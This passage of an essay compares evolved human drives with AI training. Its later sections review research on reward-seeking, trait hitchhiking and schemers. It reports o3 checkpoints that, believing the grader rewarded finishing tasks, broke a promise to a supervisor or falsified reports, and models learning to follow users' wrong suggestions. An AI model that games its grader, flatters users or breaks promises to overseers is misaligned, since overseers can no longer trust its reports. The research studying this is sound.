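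An animal has what she calls an intentional purpose only if it also achieves its purpose by making and using inner representations, such as a map of its surroundings or a blueprint of its goal. Her model is the dance of the honeybee. The direction of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and other bees use the dance to find it. The dance isn't a thought, because one bee performs it and others read it. An animal that made such a map inside itself and then followed it would have a primitive thought about where to go.

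By this standard, having a function isn't enough to make something a representation, so a heart doesn't represent circulation. But sexual desire does represent something, since people think about what they want and plan how to get it. The question is which of its functions it represents. Papineau discusses this example in *Is Representation Rife?*. Sexual desire leads to sex, sex to conception and conception to children, and selection would not have favoured the desire without the later steps. If a desire represents whatever selection favoured it for doing, it isn't obvious why sexual desire should represent only sex, and not conception or children as well.

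David Papineau answers with the philosopher Karen Neander's idea of asking what would show that a particular body part had failed. If the muscles aren't getting oxygen, the heart may be at fault and the lungs healthy. If the blood in the lungs isn't picking up oxygen, the lungs have failed, so their specific function is to supply the blood with oxygen. Similarly, when a couple have sex and don't conceive, the fault may lie in their sperm or eggs. Papineau thinks that only an absence of sex shows that sexual desire has failed, so the desire represents sex. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), he applies the same reasoning to thirst and the desire for social esteem. Thirst has fulfilled its function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from helping.

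The test is too simple as it stands. A prisoner in solitary confinement may have a healthy sexual desire but no sex. Papineau could reply that sexual desire has failed only if it doesn't lead to sex when there is an opportunity, and his conclusion would still follow.

More fundamentally, the answer depends on which system the desire belongs to. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether the signal in a frog's brain that makes it snap at passing flies represents flies or just small, dark, moving things. Papineau accepts that the signal can represent a fly for the system that catches prey and a source of nutrients for the system that digests it. He admits in a footnote that the same problem arises for human beliefs. If sexual desire is part of a larger system for conceiving children, a belief about a possible sexual partner becomes a belief about a possible co-parent. He gets a definite answer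 only by insisting that the system of beliefs and desires is the relevant one.

That choice seems reasonable for people, because their plans show what would satisfy them. For example, a couple who use a condom plan to have sex without conceiving. A person can also want a child, but that is an additional desire.

### How a drive can lose its function

Even if sexual desire doesn't represent reproduction, it has reproduction as a function, and one could argue that this is enough to make reproduction a purpose. According to Metapsychology's review of her *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan denies that there is a principled line between a person's purposes and merely biological ones. In an earlier defence of her theory, she argues that conscious intentions have functions too, which coincide with what the person has in mind. On this view, a woman who takes the pill has two real purposes that conflict,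 because her intention has the function of preventing conception and her sexual desire has the function of leading to it. Reproduction would still be one of her purposes, even though her intention to prevent conception keeps overriding it.

Subrena Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, objects that this conflates two kinds of purpose. Drawing on the distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations, she argues that a person's intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense and the brain mechanisms behind them in the ultimate sense, so the intentions can't be reduced to the mechanisms' functions. Her distinction fits contraception well. A woman who uses contraception can reconsider her intention to avoid pregnancy, and may drop it if her circumstances change, but she can't reconsider the function of her sexual desire, which depends on what happened to her ancestors. Millikan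 could accept this difference and still call both of them purposes, so the disagreement is partly about the word. On either usage, the function of sexual desire gives the woman no reason to want a child.

A woman's sexual desire isn't defective just because she is on the pill and doesn't conceive. Millikan explains in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes* that a biological mechanism needs supporting conditions to do what selection favoured it for doing. The pill removes one of those conditions by preventing ovulation. Her desire works as it always has, but it no longer leads to conception.

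Over a longer period, though, a trait can lose its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of emus, whose wings are no longer for flying, although selection favoured their ancestors' forelimbs because they made flight possible. Some philosophers therefore tie a trait's function to recent selection. On their theory, sexual desire would lose its reproductive function if, for long enough, people with stronger desire left no more descendants than others. The desire might then remain as a leftover, or selection might maintain it for another reason, such as its effect on relationships.

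In Britain, the link between having more sexual partners and having more children seems to have disappeared only in the 1960s, and sex still produces many unplanned children. So sexual desire has probably not lost its function yet. If it ever does, it will clearly have outlasted its purpose in the sense that an emu's wing has, but without anyone having changed their mind.

### Two closer counterparts

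A person can give up the aim of having children. Suppose a woman wants a baby, so she and her husband have sex on the days when she is most likely to conceive, sometimes when neither is in the mood. After two years they decide that they don't want children, and she has a copper coil fitted. She still enjoys sex with her husband.

She had two separate wants for the same act. Her wish to have sex on a particular Thursday depended on her plan to conceive, and it ended with the plan, as the commuter's wish to catch the train did. Her sexual desire existed before she wanted a baby and never depended on wanting one, so it is not a hardened goal. It would be accurate but misleading to say only that she once wanted sex in order to have a child, no longer wants a child, and still wants sex, because that description fits a hardened goal exactly. A goal would have hardened if, for example, a couple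 with no interest in sex started having it only to conceive, came to enjoy it, and carried on after their family was complete.

The vasectomy studies come closest to evidence on such cases, since many of the men had presumably once wanted a child. But the Bavarian survey didn't cover what the men had felt while trying to conceive, so it can't show how much of their earlier interest in sex was instrumental.

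Another counterpart to the hardening of instrumental goals takes many generations. In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin described how a behaviour that animals have to learn could become innate, even though parents can't genetically pass on what they have learned. Biologists now call this the Baldwin effect.

For example, suppose that birds on an island can eat shellfish only by dropping them on rocks. A young bird takes 30 days to discover this, and on each of those hungry days it has a 1 per cent chance of dying, so about 74 per cent survive. Some birds inherit a slight liking for dropping things. They make the discovery in 25 days, and about 78 per cent of them survive, a relative advantage of around 5 per cent. The liking spreads, as do later variants that strengthen it. Eventually, from their first day out of the nest, young birds drop whatever they can pick up, before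 they have any idea that doing so might get them food.

Then the shellfish die out. The first birds, which dropped things to get food, would have given up after enough failures, but their distant descendants go on dropping pebbles because they like it. Across the whole lineage, this looks very much like hardening. It also complicates the first of the six tests, because the early birds expected food when they dropped a shellfish, so some members of the lineage had the end in mind.

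No single bird went through the change, however. The early birds used dropping as a means of getting food, while the later ones liked dropping from birth. The liking came from gene variants that happened to shorten the time a young bird needed to learn, not from the early birds' expectation of food. And the early birds wanted food, which isn't the same as wanting fitness. So even if a human drive had this kind of history, it would not follow that anyone had ever wanted sex or food for the sake of their genes.

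Hunger and sexual desire probably did not begin as instrumental goals. If Robson is right that such wants evolved before much intelligence did, animals had not worked out that sex leads to offspring before they wanted it. A narrower and more recent human taste is a better candidate. Researchers would need evidence that people learned the behaviour before they evolved a liking for it, which is hard to find because wants leave no fossils. A learned practice did change selection when early farmers' new diet favoured gene variants for digesting starch, but the known change was in digestion rather than in a want.

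### Giving up a final end

People who reject reproduction usually aren't rejecting one of their own final ends, so they don't show what happens when an agent does. Someone who has lost faith in a cause is a better example. Suppose a revolutionary wants his party's victory for its own sake. He moves to a cold industrial town, prints leaflets at night, saves money for the party and learns to speak in public, all to help achieve it. After ten years he decides that the victory would be worthless.

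He no longer has a reason to print leaflets or to live in the town. If he is reasonably consistent, he will stop wanting to do either. He will still want his savings, because money is useful for almost anything else he might care about. When a goal serves several ends, abandoning one of them removes only the reason that end gave for pursuing the goal.

Public speaking may be different. If he has come to love holding an audience's attention, he might carry on for another cause, or sell kitchen knives at a market. That love is a hardened goal, and it can outlast the purpose he first adopted it for. He will also still get hungry after changing his mind, because his hunger never depended on the party.

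These are claims about what consistency requires, and people aren't always consistent. The revolutionary might print leaflets for another year out of pride, or because his friends are at the press. Allport mentions industrial research in which workers sped up for an incentive and kept the faster pace after it ended. A want that someone adopted by reasoning can persist for a while without having become an end in itself.

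The revolutionary must also have had a reason to judge the victory worthless. Perhaps he saw how many people it would hurt, and cared about them. That concern didn't come from his loyalty to the party, and it can now give him something else to do. An agent whose every want came from a single final end would have no separate concern, so it is harder to see how it could decide that its end was worthless, although it might discover that the end was impossible or made no sense. If it did give up the end, and none of its means had hardened, it would have nothing left to want if it were consistent.

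Evolved drives persist in people who don't want children because those drives evolved separately from any wish for descendants. This is evidence about wants with that history, but it doesn't show how many of another agent's wants share it, and the agent's behaviour may not show that either. Suppose three students are reading chemistry in a library. One wants to pass an exam, another started for the exam but now reads for pleasure, and the third has been curious about chemicals since she was small. If the university cancels the exam, the first student will probably leave, unless he also needs chemistry for a job. The other two will stay, and only someone who knows their past could tell which of them had ever cared about the exam.

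## What the comparison with evolution shows about trained AI systems

To make a language model, developers first train a neural network to predict text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score depends on what the model writes or does, and as with the three students reading chemistry, models that behave the same way may do so for different reasons.

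Natural selection, like AI training, works on results. Nate Soares relied on this similarity in his 2022 post on the "sharp left turn", and he and Eliezer Yudkowsky did so again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument, the evolution analogy, has a modest conclusion and a much more ambitious one.

### Two conclusions

The argument for the modest conclusion goes roughly like this:

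1. Natural selection favoured whatever in human brains led to genetic fitness.
2. People don't want genetic fitness. They want things that used to go with it, such as food, sex and friendship. When they became clever enough to understand reproduction, they used the knowledge to make contraceptives.
3. Developers make AI systems by a similar process, repeatedly changing a system in ways that improve its score.
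4. A trained system may therefore want things that went with a high score during training, and not what its developers trained it for.

One real case is enough to establish this weak conclusion, which is only that such a thing can happen. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it.

The strong conclusion, that a very capable system trained by anything like present methods will by default depart catastrophically from its makers' wishes, requires several further steps. The first is that abilities carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does. Soares argues that they do, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about reasoning and planning, and a system that reasons badly soon runs into facts that show its mistakes, while no fact would show it that it wants the wrong thing. The system must also get options as new to it as contraception was to people. Finally, what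 it wants most must leave no room for humans, and people must be unable to stop it in time.

The human case illustrates the first two steps quite well. People's intelligence let them do things that no ancestor did, and it didn't make them care about fitness. The case is much less informative about the last two steps, because selection couldn't foresee contraception or intervene when it appeared, whereas developers can look for problems and retrain a model. One case also can't show how often something happens, even if people have departed from fitness as far as Soares thinks, which is disputed.

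### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI and psychology, objects that selection had no constant target for people to depart from. A genotype's fitness is relative to that of its rivals, and the traits that raise it change when the climate changes, another species arrives or a better variant appears. Selection may also favour a trait in one region but not in the next, and it doesn't even have to raise average fitness. Sotala therefore treats fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, rather than as selection's goal.

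A defender of the analogy can answer that a rule may stay the same while the ways of meeting it change. A chess player tries to win against every opponent, though the winning moves differ each time. Some ways of increasing fitness were also very stable. Eating kept animals alive through every change of climate, yet selection produced hunger rather than a desire for descendants.

But Sotala's objection does weaken the third premise. If developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, they apply the same written standard many thousands of times. Natural selection never applied such a standard to organisms that could read it. Training may therefore be more likely to produce a system whose goal is what the standard measures. That goal may still differ from what the developers meant by the standard, since "write good code" is vaguer than any set of tests, and developers often change their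 tasks and graders during training.

### Genomes, rewards and a designer called Ev

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects instead that the analogy compares the wrong things. Selection shapes a genome, which builds a brain that can learn, with reward circuitry that makes some experiences pleasant and others painful. Most of what an adult wants then develops through learning within one lifetime. Developers shape an AI system more directly, because training adjusts the connections in the network itself.

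People alive today learned their tastes in the modern world, not in the Pleistocene. A child who eats ice cream enjoys it and learns to want more, which is how learning usually works. The mismatch arose earlier, between the reward circuitry and fitness. Singh and colleagues' simulations had the same two levels, with an outer search that chose the rewards and an agent that then learned from them.

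Pope therefore prefers to compare a model's training with human learning within a lifetime. The brain's reward circuitry corresponds to the developers' rewards, and an adult's values correspond to whatever values the model ends up with. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* agrees, arguing that brains and language models both begin as networks with largely random local connections, learn by prediction and reward, and take in a great deal of language.

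According to the essay, a genome cannot specify a creature that reliably grows up wanting something highly abstract in whatever environment it lives in. If so, evolution's failure to produce such a creature is very weak evidence that training will fail. It would be better evidence against choosing only a network's architecture and learning settings and hoping that good values follow, but nobody is trying to do that.

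Over a lifetime, people learn to value many of the things that have rewarded them, but they don't usually want reward itself. A woman who believes that heroin would feel better than anything she has ever done may refuse it because she cares about her children, even though that care came partly from her reward circuitry. An AI model could similarly learn from its rewards without learning to want them, which might be good or bad depending on what it learned to want instead.

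Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, replies to Pope with an imaginary designer called Ev, who wants creatures that pursue genetic fitness. Like an AI developer, Ev sets up a learning system, chooses what will reward it, and lets it learn. Ev is pleased when the creatures eat, mate and raise large families, but is then surprised when they invent contraception.

This reply is effective because Ev works at both of Pope's levels and still fails. Even an intelligent designer would find it hard to choose rewards that lead to the right wants in untested conditions. However, Ev might not have been surprised if Ev had first tested how the creatures responded to contraceptives. A developer can similarly put a model into a simulated new situation, see what it does, and change the rewards before releasing it. Such tests help with any option the designer can think of, but a creature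 cleverer than its designer might find one that the designer never considered and so never tested.

### When experiments can replace the analogy

According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, broad comparisons may have been reasonable in 2005, when nobody could study systems like today's. The essay gives the example of estimating a war's casualties. The average of past wars is a sensible starting point before the war begins, but once people have begun to count the dead, even a poor count is better. Developers can now observe how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations, so the essay argues that evolution should no longer be part of the case.

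This seems right for the weak conclusion, and by 2022 experiments had already begun to replace the analogy. That year, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this result together with an older one, a program that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by learning to recognise which hospital had taken them. Both results show, without relying on evolution, that a system can learn something that goes with success in training but differs from what its makers intended.

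These results are now mainly of historical interest, because neither system could reason about its training. The game-playing agent could not represent the fact that people wanted it to collect a coin, much as early humans did not know that evolution had shaped their drives.

The strong conclusion is harder to test by experiment, since it concerns systems more capable than any researchers have tested, with options no test has offered. A defender of the analogy could say that present models behave well for the same reason that people had many children before contraception. That would make present models an imperfect guide to future systems, but it wouldn't make evolution a good one. Another commenter on the essay states the worry without mentioning evolution: a system's good score in training doesn't show how it got the score, so developers can't be confident about what it will do elsewhere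 until they study it further.

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned a later step in the argument, that strange drives lead to catastrophe. He accepts that training may leave a model with drives that no human shares, but he thinks such a model could still follow instructions safely. In his view, developers need the model to behave well in the situations it will actually encounter, including when it has a chance to do harm, but don't need its deepest motivations to match their own.

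People routinely rely on workers whose drives don't serve the job, as long as something keeps those drives in check. A hungry shop assistant doesn't usually eat the stock, although her hunger evolved long before shops and is of no use to her employer. She also wants to keep her job and be honest, and someone may be watching. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably ask what happens when she can take over the shop and nobody can punish her. Carlsmith's answer works only if the system keeps following instructions even when it could get much more of what it wants by disobeying. The human case doesn't settle whether it would, because only some people keep their promises when doing so badly harms their own interests.

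In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel goes further and denies that language models have drives of this kind. He traces values to the need of living things to constantly maintain themselves or die. Natural selection gave animals internal signals of what helps or threatens their survival, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. A language model produces text for other people and doesn't have to maintain itself, so he argues that its goals come from the user's prompt. He thinks it has no built-in motive for self-preservation or dominance, and that it absorbs human values from human writing.

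He is right that nothing in a language model's origin corresponds to hunger. But its goals need not come only from prompts, because reinforcement learning can add preferences that no user asked for. In some of the experiments below, models acted on what they believed about their grader, even against the wishes of the people they were supposed to serve.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

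Training isn't evolution, but both make some things more common and others rarer. The same equation can describe the change in each case.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes, choosing only the tamest. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) looked for the same kind of side effect in language models. They call it trait hitchhiking. A trait hitchhikes if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but it still becomes more or less common because of which answers training makes more likely.

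They give each answer a score, s, for how much of the trait it shows. For each answer they also calculate ω, its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait, T, is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits change under natural selection, can also describe how training changes the average level of a trait in a model's answers. Its first term is the covariance between an answer's score for the trait and the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. This term is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. The second term covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait that can be read off the answer itself, since a flattering sentence is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote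 it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first term works. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and 75 per cent of those are correct, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. Then 60 per cent of all answers are correct. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.7, which keeps the total at 100 per cent. Flattering answers now make up 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.43 of the total, a rise of three percentage points, although the reward depended only on correctness.

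To test this on a real model, Soubki and colleagues trained a small one, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic, and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a suggested answer, except in a control condition. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They trained each model for 100 steps and repeated every condition three times. They then gave the models 512 questions with wrong suggestions, and changed the suggestion to see whether the answer changed with it.

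Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. In the 10 and 25 per cent conditions, and in the control run, changing the suggestion had almost no effect at the end of training. The equation's estimates of the total change were within 0.033 of the measured values.

The good fit is expected, because the equation follows from the definition of an average and holds for any change in probabilities. The experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from a sample of answers. Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and can't forecast a training run on its own.

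Following suggestions is more like a taste for sugar than a fox's floppy ears. The taste for sugar helped people's ancestors because sugar went with nourishment, and copying suggestions helped the model get rewards. If a suggestion is right 90 per cent of the time, a model that is bad at arithmetic can score 90 per cent by copying it. The researchers' simpler simulation, which used a table of 8,192 combinations of prompt and action, is closer to the foxes. The trait had no effect on reward there, but it still spread in some runs, where it was more common among good actions.

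Neither case shows that the model wanted anything. A model that copies suggestions might be trying to please the user, or it might have a fixed habit of choosing whichever letter appears in the prompt, and the equation applies equally to both possibilities.

Other researchers are trying to predict which reasons for acting will spread during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this process to updating a prior probability. A pattern of thought is more likely to survive training if it was likely to arise in the first place and if its consequences lead training to reinforce it. One such pattern is to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that this pattern becomes more likely as training becomes more varied, because the same reasoning can earn rewards in almost every task.

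Simple arithmetic shows why variety in training tasks might matter. Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 10 per cent each time it earns a reward, and training lasts 100 rounds. If every round uses the same task, a trick that works on that task and a general strategy of pleasing the grader both grow about 13,800-fold, so whichever was rarer stays rarer. If the rounds are divided equally among ten tasks, each trick grows only 2.6-fold, because it works on only one task, while the general strategy still grows 13,800-fold. Even if the general strategy started out 1,000 times rarer than each trick, it ends up about five times as common as each. This exaggerates the effect, because a model would seldom try such a rare strategy and so would seldom earn a reward with it.

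Teun van der Weij and colleagues want to replace arguments of this kind with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the different training pressures that make a trait more common. They hope that knowing which pressure is responsible for a misaligned trait will let developers address the cause.

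### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

Early humans couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. A language model may have a good deal of information about its own training, since its training data includes text about reinforcement learning and coding tasks often come with visible tests.

There is evidence that some models think about their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their written reasoning on tests designed to elicit this. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation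 of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

A model can think about its grader without acting on those thoughts. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and one that sincerely tries to help will do the same thing whenever the grader rewards helping. Asking the model isn't reliable either, since it may recognise the question as a test.

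The researchers solved this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained it further on thousands of false documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, about what the grader prefers and what someone else prefers. For example, one copy of the model learned that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

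The opposing preference matters because in earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model with the goal of helping users might then do what the grader liked because it inferred that users liked it too.

They measured the result as

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite)

where f is a feature such as double quotation marks, R is the share of answers that have it, and logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). In each condition the other party prefers the opposite of what the grader prefers. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader. Using logarithms makes it possible to compare a feature that is already in nearly every answer with one that appears in half of them.

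To check the method, they first trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the copies but measured the user-pleasing one as leaning slightly towards the grader. The original model had that leaning too, so the extra training may not have fully removed it.

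They then applied the method to four checkpoints, saved versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. They made 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average across these tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

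A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish its work. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, out of roughly 300 per condition.

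| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. The motive was often explicit in the model's written reasoning, too. But both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, and the researchers suspect that this made all the models more honest. Both conditions reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, so the difference between conditions is more informative than either percentage.

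Teaching models to cheat on tests also made them more reward-seeking. On one coding feature, it raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or not varied enough, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3. Results from two models are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

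If the o3 result is right, it changes how the evolution analogy applies. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, whereas a man's sexual desire doesn't depend on his beliefs about genetic fitness and persists when he learns that a vasectomy has made him infertile. The checkpoint acted less like a person with evolved drives than like someone who wants fitness itself and changes his habits whenever he learns a better way to get it, which evolution doesn't seem to have produced.

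The phrase "what it was trained for" can therefore mean either the score that training increases or what the developers hoped the score would measure. Evolution has an equivalent only of the score, since nobody hoped for anything. People did not come to want what selection favoured, and the evolution analogy predicts that models will likewise not learn to pursue the score. A reward-seeking model has learned to pursue it, at the expense of what the developers wanted. Such a model supports the weak conclusion if the phrase means what the developers hoped for, but counts against the analogy if it means the score.

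### How a means could harden in training

Because a model can represent its grader, it could adopt a kind of behaviour as a means to a high score and later come to pursue that behaviour for its own sake, as the runner did with running. No early human could have done this with reproduction as the original goal.

Suppose a model works out early in its training that its grader gives high marks for admitting mistakes, and starts admitting them for that reason. Over many thousands of tasks, training strengthens whatever in the network produces the admissions. The reasoning about the grader always leads to the same answer, so a version of the model that skips it scores just as well. Eventually the model might admit its mistakes even after learning that the grader no longer rewards this. That would be a hardened goal if the model also looked for new ways to be honest when the usual one was unavailable,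 but a habit if it only repeated a familiar phrase.

Hardening could be welcome in this example but unwelcome in a model that had begun to cheat to raise its score. Reward-seeking itself could also harden. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some further purpose, such as preventing developers from changing the model. Researchers call the second kind a schemer if it is playing along to serve a long-term goal of its own.

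Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests how a schemer might become a model that seeks high scores for their own sake. ("Fitness" here means success at being selected in training, not genetic fitness.) A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, which is that it should seek a high score only while this serves its long-term goal. If seeking a high score is always the best strategy during training, the model never has to act on that condition. The extra reasoning might then gradually disappear, while the model goes on seeking high scores.

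This is the closest parallel to the runner among current ideas about AI, and it is speculative. Redwood Research also allows that the extra reasoning may never have arisen. In that case the model would have sought high scores from the beginning, much as a teenager feels sexual desire without first having wanted a child. An observer who saw only the finished model would have trouble telling these histories apart.

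The results from o3 give some evidence against hardening, at least for breaking promises. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the false documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. After it read that the grader rewards honesty, the rate fell to 9 per cent. If promise-breaking had become an end in itself, or even a firm habit, a new belief about the grader should not have reduced it so much. The promise-breaking was more like the commuter's wish to catch her train, which she gave up when she heard that the office was shut.

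One reason for caution is that the documents may have reduced promise-breaking partly by drawing attention to honesty. Another is that further training alters a network in a way that reading a fact in a newspaper doesn't alter a person's brain, so the training may have weakened an established tendency directly instead of removing the reason for it. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure can't show whether the checkpoint valued the grader's approval for its own sake, because both kinds of reward-seeking model respond to what they believe the grader rewards.

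A better test would follow one behaviour through training. Researchers could teach a model that its grader likes a certain behaviour, then reward that behaviour for a long time and save checkpoints. They could then teach each checkpoint that the grader's preference has changed. If the behaviour was coming to depend less on what the model believed about the grader, this news should have less effect on later checkpoints. The researchers would also need a second model that received the same rewards without learning about the grader. If its behaviour became just as persistent, repetition would explain the result, and there would be no reason to think that a means had become an end.

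### Wants after a rejected end

None of these experiments tests what a model would want after rejecting one of its own final ends. The false documents changed only what o3 believed its grader would reward, not whatever made the grader's approval matter to it. The revolutionary in the earlier example came to think that his party's victory was worthless, whereas o3's situation is more like his being told that leaflets don't work, after which he would try something else for the same cause.

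Removing the grader wouldn't test this either. Once nobody was supervising, a model that wanted approval only for protection would have no reason to keep seeking it, but it would still have its original goal. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would still want it but would have no opportunity to get it.

Researchers would need a model whose final goal they knew, and a behaviour it had demonstrably adopted to serve that goal. The copies of gpt-oss-120b trained to please one party might be a starting point, since their main goal is at least roughly known. The model would then have to give up its goal for a reason it accepted. Retraining it to want something else would be simpler, but that would replace the goal without giving the model a reason to abandon it, and might also change the behaviour. The researchers would have to show that the model had given up the goal and hadn't merely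 stopped mentioning it.
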